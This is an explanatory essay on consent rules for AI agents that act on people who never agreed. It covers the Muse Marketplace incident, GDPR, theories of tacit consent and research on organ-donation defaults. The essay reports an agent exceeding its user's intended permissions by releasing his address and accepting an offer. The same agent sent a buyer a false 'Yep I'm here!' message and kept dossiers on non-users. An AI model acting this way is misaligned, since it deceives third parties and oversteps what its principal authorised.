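# Opt-out and opt-in rules for AI agents that act on people who never agreed

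## Opt-in, opt-out and the strangers an AI agent acts on

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as sending mail or buying goods, with little step-by-step human direction. Some of those actions affect people who never signed up for the software, including the recipient of an email, the owner of a shop, or someone named in another person's messages. An opt-in rule bars the agent from acting until the affected person says yes, while an opt-out rule lets it act until that person says no. Regulators have faced this choice before, with sales calls, bulk email and web tracking. The same choice arose again in the 2020s, when companies began to sell agents to the general public.

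A sale in September 2026 shows who the parties are. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online from Toronto, had listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He let Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, handle his listings for the day. Muse accepted a buyer's low offer and gave out Robb's home address. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, took the rest of the story from a screenshot in which Muse told Robb what had happened. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account falsely told him "Yep I'm here!" The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized from Robb's account and offered to try another day. Robb learned of all this late that night.

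Robb was the principal, the person the agent acted for. Meta was the operator, because it runs Muse on its own cloud computers and sets the agent's tools and limits. One person can be both principal and operator, as when a programmer runs an agent at home. The buyer was a third party, someone the agent's act affected who was neither its principal nor its operator.

The argument that followed concerned only the first two. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that when Meta had looked into similar reports, Muse had turned out to be following instructions and had asked for permission. Robb answered that it had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was already there. The explanation came out some weeks later. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported that Robb had clicked "always allow" when he first connected Muse to his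 Marketplace profile, and that he had put his pickup address into a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. (Muse also made a plain mistake on another of his items, suggesting that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that one.)

Robb could permit the release of his own address and a bad price for his own keyboard. Even if Meta was right on every disputed point, he could not agree to a wasted trip on the buyer's behalf. The buyer made an offer and asked where to come, so he had agreed to buy a keyboard from somebody who would be there to hand it over. It is doubtful that he had also agreed to deal with software, since the replies came from Robb's account and were written as if by him. Some of what went wrong has little to do with consent, because telling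 a buyer that the seller is home when he is not would be a fault even if the buyer had agreed to deal with an agent.

Muse's safeguards have the same gap. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a second agent called Sentinel, which runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does on the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta also promises that Muse will negotiate for its user and sell a car for a higher price. The announcement describes no step in which anyone asks the other party for consent.

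### The basic terms

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can carry out the last step of a task itself. A chatbot can help draft an email. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. The technical difference is a loop in which a language model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. An agent can keep running this loop while the person it acts for is asleep.

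Under an opt-in rule, AI agents that book tables by phone may call a restaurant only after its owner has agreed to such calls, while under an opt-out rule they may call until she tells them to stop. An owner who states her choice gets what she wants under either rule. The rules differ for an owner who never responds, who gets no calls under opt-in and all of them under opt-out. The default is what happens to a person who says nothing. Whether her silence can ever count as agreement is a separate question, which depends partly on whether she knew she had a choice.

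A consent mechanism is a procedure for asking for a yes or no, recording the answer and following it. Muse's permission prompt, with its "always allow" option, is an example, though it operates only between Meta and its user. Robb had a common problem with it: the yes it recorded turned out to cover more than he had meant.

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of what a person or a website's owner wants. For example, the owner can add a line to robots.txt, a small text file on the website, asking automated visitors to stay out of a certain folder. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a technical barrier enforces the request.

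### Five kinds of act

An agent can act on a third party in five ways: contact them, collect data about them, disclose data about them, publish something about them, or transact with them. One message can do several of these at once, but the distinctions still matter because both the harm and the chance of undoing it differ from one to the next.

Contacting someone covers email, chat messages and phone calls. The "Yep I'm here!" message and the apology were both contacts, but neither was a cold approach because the buyer was already in the conversation. A contact doesn't have to sound like software. Constantin notes that Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse.

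An agent can collect data about third parties without their noticing. In October 2026 Time examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can open through the agent's file browser. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes pages that Muse updates every hour on the people who appear in its user's chats, messages and emails. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have quarrelled about, and the alliances and tensions within the group. Muse also keeps pages on people who do not use it. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings and replied that Muse remembers what matters to the user, including information about others "that you choose to share", where "you" is the principal. A user can tell Muse to forget something about a friend, but the friend has no such command, and Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse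 AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reported that there is no way to opt out. Meta says that it keeps each user's data away from its advertising system and from other users' agents, which limits where the information goes, but the friend still had no say in whether Muse gathered it.

Disclosing data means passing it to someone who did not have it. In the keyboard sale, the address belonged to the principal, so the question was whether Robb had allowed its release. An agent can also disclose other people's data. In Meta's announcement, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. An agent that forwards those restrictions to a caterer has disclosed something about the friends, and a diet can reveal an illness or a religion. Most guests would be glad for the caterer to have the list, but they might not want the agent to send it to a health insurer.

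Publishing about a person differs from disclosure because anyone can be the audience. An agent that runs a homeowner's website might post a page about a builder who did poor work. The builder could ignore an email, but ignoring the page would not stop future customers from reading it. Robb's negative rating was also published, though by a human, and it stung for the same reason.

Transacting means buying, selling, booking or bargaining, and the third party is often a company. The principal's permission can count for more here than it did with the keyboard buyer. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds while a case goes on, against a tool from the AI company Perplexity that shops on Amazon's site for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block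 On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that it did so because Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the court sees the user as the one who accesses a site through such an agent. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

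So, at least under this statute, a customer who is allowed to enter a shop is also allowed to send an agent in. The ruling does not establish that the shop has agreed. It came at an early stage of the case and settled a question about hacking law. Amazon can still use technical means to block agents, and Constantin reports that it has blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

### What needs no consent, and what an agent changes

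It does not follow from this list that an agent needs a yes for everything on it. People do most of these things to one another every day without asking. A job seeker writes to a manager she has never met. Somebody reads a stranger's public web page, or reviews a restaurant, or makes a note that a friend does not eat meat. Nobody has been wronged. For first contact a strict opt-in rule even runs into a circle, because the usual way to ask a stranger for permission to write is to write. (Strangers can break the circle by stating their wishes in advance, which is what preference signals are for.)

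There is much to support the view that an agent may do whatever its principal may do by hand. A secretary's letter is as acceptable as the employer's own, and a polite enquiry does not become an imposition because a program drafted it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about who "accesses" a shop also gives this view some support. But the ordinary permissions developed among people who are slow and whose time is expensive, and they depend on those facts more than anyone had reason to notice.

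The sender's effort is the clearest case, because it used to limit how many letters people sent to strangers. At ten minutes a letter, writing to a thousand strangers takes about 167 hours, or roughly four full working weeks. Anyone who has to spend that long chooses the recipients with care, and a recipient can guess that the letter is at least somewhat meant for her. An agent removes that limit because it can write the thousand letters overnight for very little money. The recipients still lose about 33 hours between them if each spends two minutes reading and deleting the letter.

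The number of users can create a separate problem even when each one behaves well. Time puts Muse's users at 4 million. If one in a thousand asks the agent to enquire about the same cheap apartment, the landlord receives 4,000 messages, each of a kind that any apartment hunter may send. One user's restraint would make no difference to the landlord. Data collection also grows with the number of users. If a typical user's messages mention only 25 people, Muse keeps about 100 million pages on people, many of whom have never opened the app. Agents can also contact people without a customer asking them to, as agents in the public experiment AI Village did when they emailed strangers.

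The faster an agent acts, the less time there is for an objection to have any effect. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto gives the example of an agent with access to a credit card. It reads the whole transaction history in under a second, and withdrawing access later does not take the data back. Even Robb, who was the principal and had the app, found out only after his buyer had gone home. A third party usually has even less chance to object in time, because she sees no approval screen and may first hear of a disclosure from whoever received the data.

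An agent's speed and low cost can also benefit the third party, which discussions of agents tend to neglect. A human salesman finds it tedious to check every name against a list of people who do not want calls, but an agent can do it with almost no effort. It can also ask a short question before making a long request, record the answer, and act on it the next time. The operator decides whether to configure it to do so. The objection that asking everybody is impractical is therefore weaker for agents than it was for the people they replace, at least where asking is not itself the nuisance.

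### Consent is one legal basis among several

When an AI agent's action involves personal data, the law may allow it without anyone's consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data, to have a legal basis. Consent is one of six such bases. The others are performing a contract with the person, meeting a legal duty, protecting somebody's life, carrying out a public task, and pursuing "legitimate interests".

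The last of these comes closest to an opt-out rule, but a controller must pass a test before relying on it. The controller must have a real interest, need the data for that interest, and weigh the interest against those of the person concerned. It may proceed without asking unless the person's interests and rights outweigh its own. The controller is the first to judge whether it passes this test, even though it wants the data. The person then has a right to object on grounds that relate to her own situation, and the controller has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If she objects to direct marketing, it must stop without exception.

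Meta launched Muse in the United States, so applying European law to the hourly pages on friends and relatives is hypothetical. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, so it does not cover a man who keeps private notes about his friends. A company that supplies the means for such notes does not get the exemption merely because its customer does. If the company counts as a controller, it needs a legal basis for processing each friend's data. The friend has given no consent and signed no contract, so the likely basis is legitimate interests, which gives the friend a right to object. Sensitive facts, such as an illness, need a further justification.

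A right to object is of little use to someone who does not know the page exists, so the GDPR also requires controllers, with some exceptions, to inform people whose data they got from somebody else, normally within a month. An agent makes it harder to say who must give that notice. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026 to list the open problems of agent security and privacy. A single agent may combine one firm's model with another's control software, plug-ins from several more, and the user's own stored memory, while existing law assigns duties by role. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that the duties exist but do not fit neatly onto such a chain. A friend who objects to her page could write to the user, the company that runs the agent or the maker of the model, and each might have grounds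 for referring her to another.

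## When silence counts as agreement

Most of the strangers an agent affects will never respond to it. An opt-out rule lets the agent go ahead anyway, and defenders of the rule usually say these people agreed because they could have opted out and did not. Philosophers have argued about that inference since the seventeenth century, first about citizens and their governments and more recently about organ donors. The debate is hard to follow without separating four things that are all called consent.

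### Four meanings of consent

A person gives express consent by saying yes, signing a form or raising a hand. The philosopher A. John Simmons defined consenting as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to, according to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online summary of his 1976 article. When Matt Robb clicked "always allow", he gave Muse such a right over his Marketplace account.

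Tacit consent is silence that serves as a sign of agreement. In Simmons's example, a company chairman announces that next week's mandatory board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if each had said yes, so a member who misses the meeting cannot claim that she never agreed to the change.

Hardly anyone has expressly promised to obey a government, so John Locke argued that people tacitly consent by living in its territory. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* places this argument in section 119 of the *Second Treatise*. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, replied that staying could be a sign of consent only if it were a response to a clearly presented choice, and that most people never face one. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends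 Locke by reading his tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. On that reading, silence is evidence of whether someone agreed, whereas for Simmons it can be the agreement itself.

Hypothetical consent is a claim about what a person would say if somebody asked her. Doctors may rely on it when a patient is unconscious. John Rawls gave an imagined agreement a central place in his theory of justice, and Ronald Dworkin objected that an imagined contract is not a contract and cannot bind anyone. As *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (Estlund, 2005) sets out the objection, any good reasons people have to agree are the real basis for binding them, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. A shopkeeper might be happy to sell a lamp in her window for $50, but a buyer still may not leave $50 on the counter and take the lamp without asking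 her. AI agents make it more tempting to mistake a predicted answer for actual consent, because a model that has read years of someone's messages may predict her answers well.

Estlund himself proposes normative consent, which concerns what a person ought to agree to. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tries to organise help for the injured and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe is wrong to refuse and still has the same duty to follow her instructions as if he had agreed. Most people accept that consent can be void, for example when someone extracts it by threats, and Estlund asks why a refusal should always be valid.

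He does not extend this to every wrongful refusal. If one roommate never lets the other play the stereo, the refusals stop counting after a while. But if someone unfairly refuses to lend a friend his car, his refusal still counts, and so does a refusal to have sex. Estlund admits that he does not know exactly which refusals count. He suggests that it may depend on whether ignoring the refusal would mean interfering with someone's body or property. This question will rarely arise for an agent that wants a stranger's time or data, because the stranger usually does nothing wrong by refusing.

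### What silence needs in order to bind

Simmons gave five conditions for tacit consent:

1. The person knows that her consent is at issue.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for her.

The board meeting satisfies all five conditions. Simmons then imagines a board whose members must cut off an arm at the elbow to object. They would be just as silent, but nobody could call their silence consent.

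Real cases fail these conditions less obviously. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens arguing that any adult who dislikes the city may take his property and leave, so whoever stays has agreed to obey. Simmons allows that a formal offer like this could meet the conditions about knowledge and timing, but he doubts that it could meet the other two, because leaving means giving up home, family and friends. David Hume had made a similar point about a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. Staying aboard does not show that the man accepts the captain's rule when the alternative is to jump into the sea and drown.

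Consent in this sense is an act, and it may not match how a person feels. A board member who hates early mornings but is too embarrassed to be the only objector has consented to the Tuesday meeting. A colleague who was out of the room has not consented, even though she would have been delighted to come. Simmons also excludes behaviour that only shows that a person would agree if asked. A freelance designer who lists her email address on her website probably would not mind an enquiry from an agent, but listing the address is not consent to one, even if the enquiry doesn't need consent.

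### "They could have opted out, so they agreed"

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. She had a way to refuse.
2. Refusing would have cost her little.
3. She knew this, and knew what her silence would mean.
4. She did not refuse.
5. A person who stays silent under those conditions has agreed.

The everyday version contains only the claims that she could refuse and did not. Philosophers have tested the other claims most thoroughly on organ donation. In May 2020 England adopted an opt-out system that lets doctors take organs for transplant from people who died without recording an objection, although in practice doctors also consult the family.

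Some people may be unable to use an opt-out that formally exists. *I am in favour of organ donation*, an analysis of comments that staff of England's National Health Service made in a 2020 survey, records worries about people who are homeless, elderly or "not tech savvy". Refusing can also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Saunders (2010), in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, mentions social stigma and the discomfort of thinking about one's own death.

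Opt-out rules can also treat silence as agreement to more than a person would accept. Williams and Manson (2022), in *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’*, report that 15% of registered British donors exclude at least one organ or tissue, and that 10% exclude their corneas. England's old opt-in form asked people whether they wanted to donate all or some of their organs. Someone who stays silent under the opt-out system may never see that question. An agent's notice can have the same fault if it covers several acts at once, since a person who doesn't mind an enquiry might object strongly to the agent keeping a file about her.

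The most contested question is what a person must know for her silence to count as agreement. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argued that failing to register an objection can itself be an act of consent under the right conditions, mainly that the public is widely aware of the system. MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, answered that opt-out policies do not secure people's actual consent, and that consent also requires understanding. Saunders (2016), in *Understanding (and) consent*, replied by distinguishing the claim that there is no consent without understanding from the weaker claim that such consent is invalid. He rejected the stronger claim and questioned the weaker one.

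Ordinary contracts give Saunders some support, since people often are bound by terms they signed without reading. But a signer knows that she is signing something, while a person who has never heard of the donation scheme does not know that she is doing anything, even if most of her neighbours have heard of it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz would not count her silence as consent either, because under his definition in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, an omission is consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else may or must do.

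Even defenders of tacit consent think people must be told a good deal before their silence counts as agreement. Den Hartogh (2011), in *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs*, requires that a person be fully informed about the meaning of her silence, and considers the objection that no one can guarantee this for every citizen. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, concedes that England's change to opt-out may have been badly timed if the pandemic kept people from hearing about it. He points out that critics who would rather make everyone choose would also have to inform the public first, so public ignorance is not an objection to opt-out alone. One remedy he suggests is to write to every individual and enclose a form that objectors can return. This suits a state, which can write to each adult once, but if every operator of an AI agent did the same, people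 would find the notices a nuisance and stop reading them.

The lack of a refusal on an AI agent's record doesn't establish that a person saw its message and chose not to refuse. Unlike a chairman, who can see who is in the room when he takes silence as agreement, the agent may have no evidence that its message reached her. It may be in her spam folder, or she may have answered to an address that nobody reads.

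Whether silence amounts to agreement depends on how one uses it, and it is often weak evidence of what people want. Williams and Manson list four other explanations for silence: a person may not know the law, may not know how to object, may not have got round to it, or may have no preference. They report that before England switched to opt-out organ donation, 65% of people said they were willing to donate and 39% had registered. If everyone on the register was willing, then so were 26 of the other 61 in every hundred, or about 43%. A guess that an unregistered person was willing would therefore have lacked support more often than not. An opt-out system makes silence better evidence only to the extent that people who are not willing object. If half of them did, about 60% of the people who recorded nothing would be willing. Few people who dislike an agent's cold email will open it and object,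 so silence from a recipient is almost no evidence of agreement.

Saunders avoids the guesswork by treating silence as an act, like the silence of the board, so that a person's attitude no longer matters. De Wispelaere (2012), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, thinks this goes too far. He would require a consent procedure to have some minimum probability of matching what people want, such as more than 50%. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out donation and tacit consent*, doubts that consent needs this and adds that opt-out systems can meet the requirement anyway. The requirement seems a sensible minimum for an agent, since a procedure that records a yes from people who mostly want to say no is a bad way of asking. But meeting it would not be enough, because a procedure can match most people's wishes and still count the rest as having agreed to something they never heard of.

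### Opt-out without a claim of consent

An opt-out rule may be right even where silence is not consent. Saunders argued for this in his 2010 article, before he defended tacit consent. He used Estlund's idea to argue that most people ought to let others use their organs after death, because this can save lives with little or no burden on the donor. If they ought to agree, it does not matter that they never did. An explicit refusal still counts, even if the person's reasons are poor. He compared the scheme to inheritance, where an estate goes to the next of kin unless the owner's will leaves it to somebody else.

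Potts, Verheijde and colleagues (2010), in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation*, objected that this reasoning leads to "mandatory consent" and a policy totalitarian in scope. Manson (2013), in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, thought the charge of totalitarianism misplaced, because people may still refuse, but he raised a different objection. If nobody may take organs without consent, Manson argued, the ban still applies when someone wrongly withholds her consent, just as a poor man may not take spare belongings that their owner ought to let him have. If doctors may take organs unless somebody refuses, the argument works, but it no longer involves consent, only a right to veto.

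Manson's reading is more convincing, and it means that a supporter of opt-out must show that the act is permissible without anyone's consent. Pointing to the opt-out does not show this. There is a serious case for opt-out organ donation because it saves lives. MacKay denies that opt-out secures consent but grants that other considerations may outweigh its failure to do so. The case is much weaker for an agent that sends sales enquiries, while reading a public web page hardly needs justification.

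European data law draws the same distinction. The GDPR requires "a clear affirmative act" for consent (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*), so silence does not count. A company that relies on legitimate interests instead does not claim to have consent.

### An email, a website and a 48-hour notice

When an agent emails someone who has never dealt with it and includes an unsubscribe link at the bottom, the recipient's silence cannot authorise that email, because it has already arrived. At most, her silence could authorise the next one. She learns that her consent is at issue only if she opens the message and reads to the end, and many people delete mail from strangers unopened. The link also sets no deadline for objecting, so there is no point at which not clicking counts as an answer.

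Objecting is easy if the link works, although people have reason to be wary of links from strangers. Clicking seldom does more harm than confirming to a dishonest sender that somebody reads the address. The link therefore meets Simmons's conditions about ease and harm but not those about knowledge and time. It is useful as a stop mechanism, a procedure that can only restrict what the sender does. A second email needs some justification other than the recipient's failure to click.

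A website can bar an agent with a line in its exclusion file, robots.txt. That line is an express refusal, so the question of whether silence counts as agreement arises only for sites without it. Many owners do not know that the file exists, and nobody tells them when a new agent starts to visit. Pistilli and Trevelin similarly point out that when AI companies copy web pages in bulk, the people concerned get no notice and so no chance to consent or refuse. Owners also have no set period in which to object, since an agent can read a page minutes after it goes up and there is no closing date for objections.

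Adding a line to robots.txt is easy for someone who runs her own site and harder for someone who rents a page from a shopping platform. Blocking one agent does a site owner little harm, but if she blocks all automated visitors, her site may disappear from search results. Another difficulty, which Simmons did not list, is that an automated visitor can read a refusal in robots.txt and ignore it, whereas his chairman will act on an objection. A missing line is not consent, and even where an agent needs no consent to read a public page, it may need consent for what it does with the page afterwards.

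The closest match to the boardroom is a notice that an agent will act in 48 hours unless someone objects. Suppose a homeowner's agent writes to a builder at 6 p.m. on Friday that it will publish a page about his work at 6 p.m. on Sunday unless he objects. The notice makes clear what is at stake, how long he has to object and when that period ends, and a one-word reply is easy. But he knows this only if he has read the notice, and the period ends before most offices open on Monday. The agent could ask him to confirm receipt, but he could reply yes or no just as easily. Objecting may start a quarrel with a customer, which is unpleasant but well short of the extreme harm Simmons had in mind.

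Even a builder who reads the notice at once and ignores it has probably not agreed, because unlike the board members, he never joined a body whose chairman may put questions to him in that way. Saunders, in a passage that Williams and Manson quote, leaves it to "an appropriate authority" to decide what counts as consent, and a stranger's agent has no obvious claim to be one. The notice can still help the builder by giving him time to correct a mistake. But his silence does not make a false page true, and the homeowner did not need his consent for a page that is accurate and fair.

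Silence can more readily count as agreement among people who already have an arrangement with one another. The members of a housing cooperative might vote that their agent's draft minutes stand unless someone objects within 48 hours. They would know the rule because they had adopted it, and an objection would take one line. A member who read the draft and said nothing would then have consented in Simmons's full sense, but a member who spent those two days in hospital would not have.

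## How much the default decides

A default decides for everyone who says nothing, including some who have a preference. Experiments show that many people go along with whichever default they are given, so whoever writes the rule makes the choice for them.

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and others that residents were donors unless they declined. Both groups could change the default with one click. A third group had to choose without a default. Under the opt-in rule 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% under the opt-out rule and 79% with no default.

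The effort of one click can hardly explain a gap of 40 points. Most people in the third group, who had to answer, said yes, so opt-out left the share of yes answers about where it would have been anyway, while opt-in cut it by nearly half. For an act that most people dislike, such as a sales enquiry from a stranger's agent, the same inertia would presumably make opt-out the rule that distorts the result.

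Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Defaults versus framing* and found the effect again. They also repeated a 2002 study in which the default had changed how many people consented to receive health information. According to FORRT's *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, an entry in a database of replications, the default made no detectable difference in that replication, but more people consented when the question was phrased positively.

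*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, all comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. For yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. Results varied widely across the 58 datasets. Uptake rose significantly in 46, did not change significantly in ten, and fell significantly in two. Defaults had more influence on consumer purchases and less on environmental choices.

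Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested three explanations for the effect of defaults. People may take the default as advice, they may see it as something they already have and would lose by switching, or they may find it easier to do nothing. The effect was larger in studies whose design suggested that the default was advice or something people already had, but not in those where doing nothing was easier. The last result is weak evidence, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary that difficulty. For example, Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

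The effect of a default also depends on how long people have to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White, Jiang and Albarracín found that defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. Few people spend more than a few seconds on an unexpected message from a stranger's agent, so a default should have a strong effect in these cases.

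### From a register to a transplant

Johnson and Goldstein's paper is best known for comparing organ donation rules in European countries. In the four countries with opt-in rules, between 4% and 28% of people had registered as donors. In the seven with opt-out rules, between 86% and almost 100% counted as donors because they had not objected, so these figures are a poor guide to how many organs reach patients. When Johnson and Goldstein analyzed actual donations from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for other differences between countries, opt-out rules were associated with 16.4 deceased donors per million people, compared with 14.1 under opt-in rules, a difference of about 16%.

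Later comparisons between countries have also tended to favour opt-out. *Deceased by default* (2021) reports 7.1 more deceased-donor kidney transplants per million people in opt-out countries, although the number of patients who died waiting for a kidney did not differ significantly. Opt-out countries may also have more transplant centres or different religious views about the body, so a better test is to follow the same country before and after it changes its rule.

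*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) examined the switch to opt-out in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year in these countries, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the new law with that growth. After allowing for the trend, the study found that the switch was associated with a fall of 1.7%, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

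Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which was not statistically significant. Argentina and Wales each gained about five per million, while England lost about three. Living donors, such as people who give a kidney to a friend, fell by 29% on average. In surveys and experiments, Güntürkün and colleagues traced part of this fall to a belief that opt-out had already solved the organ shortage.

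England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out organ donation in 2020. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) report in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* that English families agreed to donation in 69% of cases in 2020 and 57% in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. The pandemic and falling trust in the health service may explain much of this, and an evaluation for the government concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent.

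The Dutch government asked every adult to register a choice and recorded those who did not answer as having "no objection". By January 2026 that category held 24% of adults, while 31% had registered a no. Doctors still consult the family, and in both countries fewer than half of families agree when the dead person had said nothing. A recorded yes carries more weight. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where the share of suitable potential donors whose organs doctors recovered was at least 32 percentage points higher among those who had registered. (Some of that difference must come from families who were more willing in the first place.)

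The default has a large effect on what a register contains but a small, uncertain effect on transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review more favourable to opt-out, also treats the consent rule as one factor among many and recommends investment in hospitals. For AI agents, the effect on registers is probably the better guide. A nurse, a surgeon or a grieving relative can still stop a transplant after the law has presumed consent, but an agent that takes a shopkeeper's silence as permission to write again sends the next message without anyone checking.

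### When the party asking wants a yes

Opt-in can fail badly to protect someone who never asked to deal with an agent when the party seeking consent also controls how people are asked. It looks like strong protection because people tend to stay with the default. But Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, calls a default "slippery" if people leave it more readily than its designers intended. Her main example is a United States rule that took effect in 2010 and barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to overdraft coverage.

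Regulators had modelled the rule on pension schemes that enrol new employees automatically. In one study, over 85% of new hires took part, nearly double the rate before automatic enrolment. But employers generally want their staff to stay in the scheme, whereas banks stood to lose overdraft fees from customers who kept the default. The rule was mainly meant to protect customers who overdrew often, but within months one large bank reported that 53% of those who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had given up that protection by agreeing to coverage, against 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times.

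The banks made it easy to say yes. They sent stamped reply cards, put a button on cash machines, and stationed employees nearby to recommend the service. Some customers could not reach their accounts online until they answered, and the banks kept asking those who said no. In one survey, almost half of those who agreed said they did it at least partly to stop the marketing. In another, over half of the people who had paid such a fee in the past year did not believe they had ever agreed to coverage.

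Willis identifies four conditions under which such a default fails: a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the people concerned, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, add that when a choice is hard to understand, people may stay with the default, but they may also leave it without knowing what they are giving up.

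A company that runs a sales agent can easily meet all four conditions. It wants the shopkeeper's consent, it has her address, and she may have no settled view about dealing with software. Asking again also costs the company almost nothing, whereas the banks had to pay the employees who stood by the cash machines. An agent could ask her every Monday, in slightly different words, until she gave in. An opt-in rule for agents would therefore need to limit repeated requests and treat a refusal or no reply as final. Willis similarly concludes that consumer protection defaults in general need substantive regulation behind them when firms have the means and motive to undo them.

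### Making the better-informed side speak

Willis was writing about defaults that regulators hope people will keep. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a rule with the opposite aim, which they called a penalty default. It sets terms that disfavor the better-informed party, who must reveal what they know to get better terms.

Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and a carrier delivered the shaft late. The owners sued for the profits they lost because of the delay. The court refused, because the carrier had no reason to expect such a loss. Under that rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

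The operator of an agent usually knows how often the agent will write, what it will store and who will receive the data, but a builder who gets the agent's first message knows none of this. The operator gains by explaining little under an opt-out rule, since people seldom object to what they have not noticed. Under an opt-in rule, the operator gets nothing until it has told the builder enough to persuade him to agree.

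*Hadley* can also support an opt-out rule. The mill owners had the unusual stake, and the court left it to them to disclose it. Similarly, a person with a special reason to avoid an agent could be expected to say so, because the operator cannot guess it. This is a fair argument when she already deals with the operator. But the mill owners had handed over the shaft and knew they were making a contract, whereas someone whose friend's agent is keeping notes on her does not know she has anything to object to.

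Scholars disagree about how far the idea of penalty defaults applies even in contract law. In FSU Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, Ayres answers Eric Posner, who had denied that contract law contains any, and the economist Eric Maskin, who had questioned the theory behind them. The overdraft rule shows a more practical weakness. It led banks to explain themselves at great length, but in one survey, 60% of the customers who agreed did so partly to avoid a fee that did not exist. A rule that requires operators of AI agents to explain themselves should therefore be accompanied by a rule against misleading explanations.

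### A model of the costs

A small model with invented numbers helps show what the choice between the two rules depends on. Suppose an agent could act on many people, for example by sending each of them an offer. A share *p* of them would welcome the act and gain *B* each. The others would each lose *C* from the act and then spend effort *e* on objecting so that it doesn't happen again. Under opt-in, only a share *s* of those who would welcome the act sign up, because the rest never get round to it.

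The average gain per person is:

- under opt-in: *psB*
- under opt-out: *pB* − (1 − *p*)(*C* + *e*)

Opt-out does better when *p*(1 − *s*)*B* is greater than (1 − *p*)(*C* + *e*). The left side is what opt-in loses by missing people who would have been glad of the act, and the right side is what opt-out costs everyone else. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* = (*C* + *e*) / (*C* + *e* + (1 − *s*)*B*)

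With *B* = 10, *C* = 1, *e* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1, this is 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14%. Opt-out would then be better even if five people in six disliked the act, because each person who welcomed it would gain far more than each of the others lost. The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

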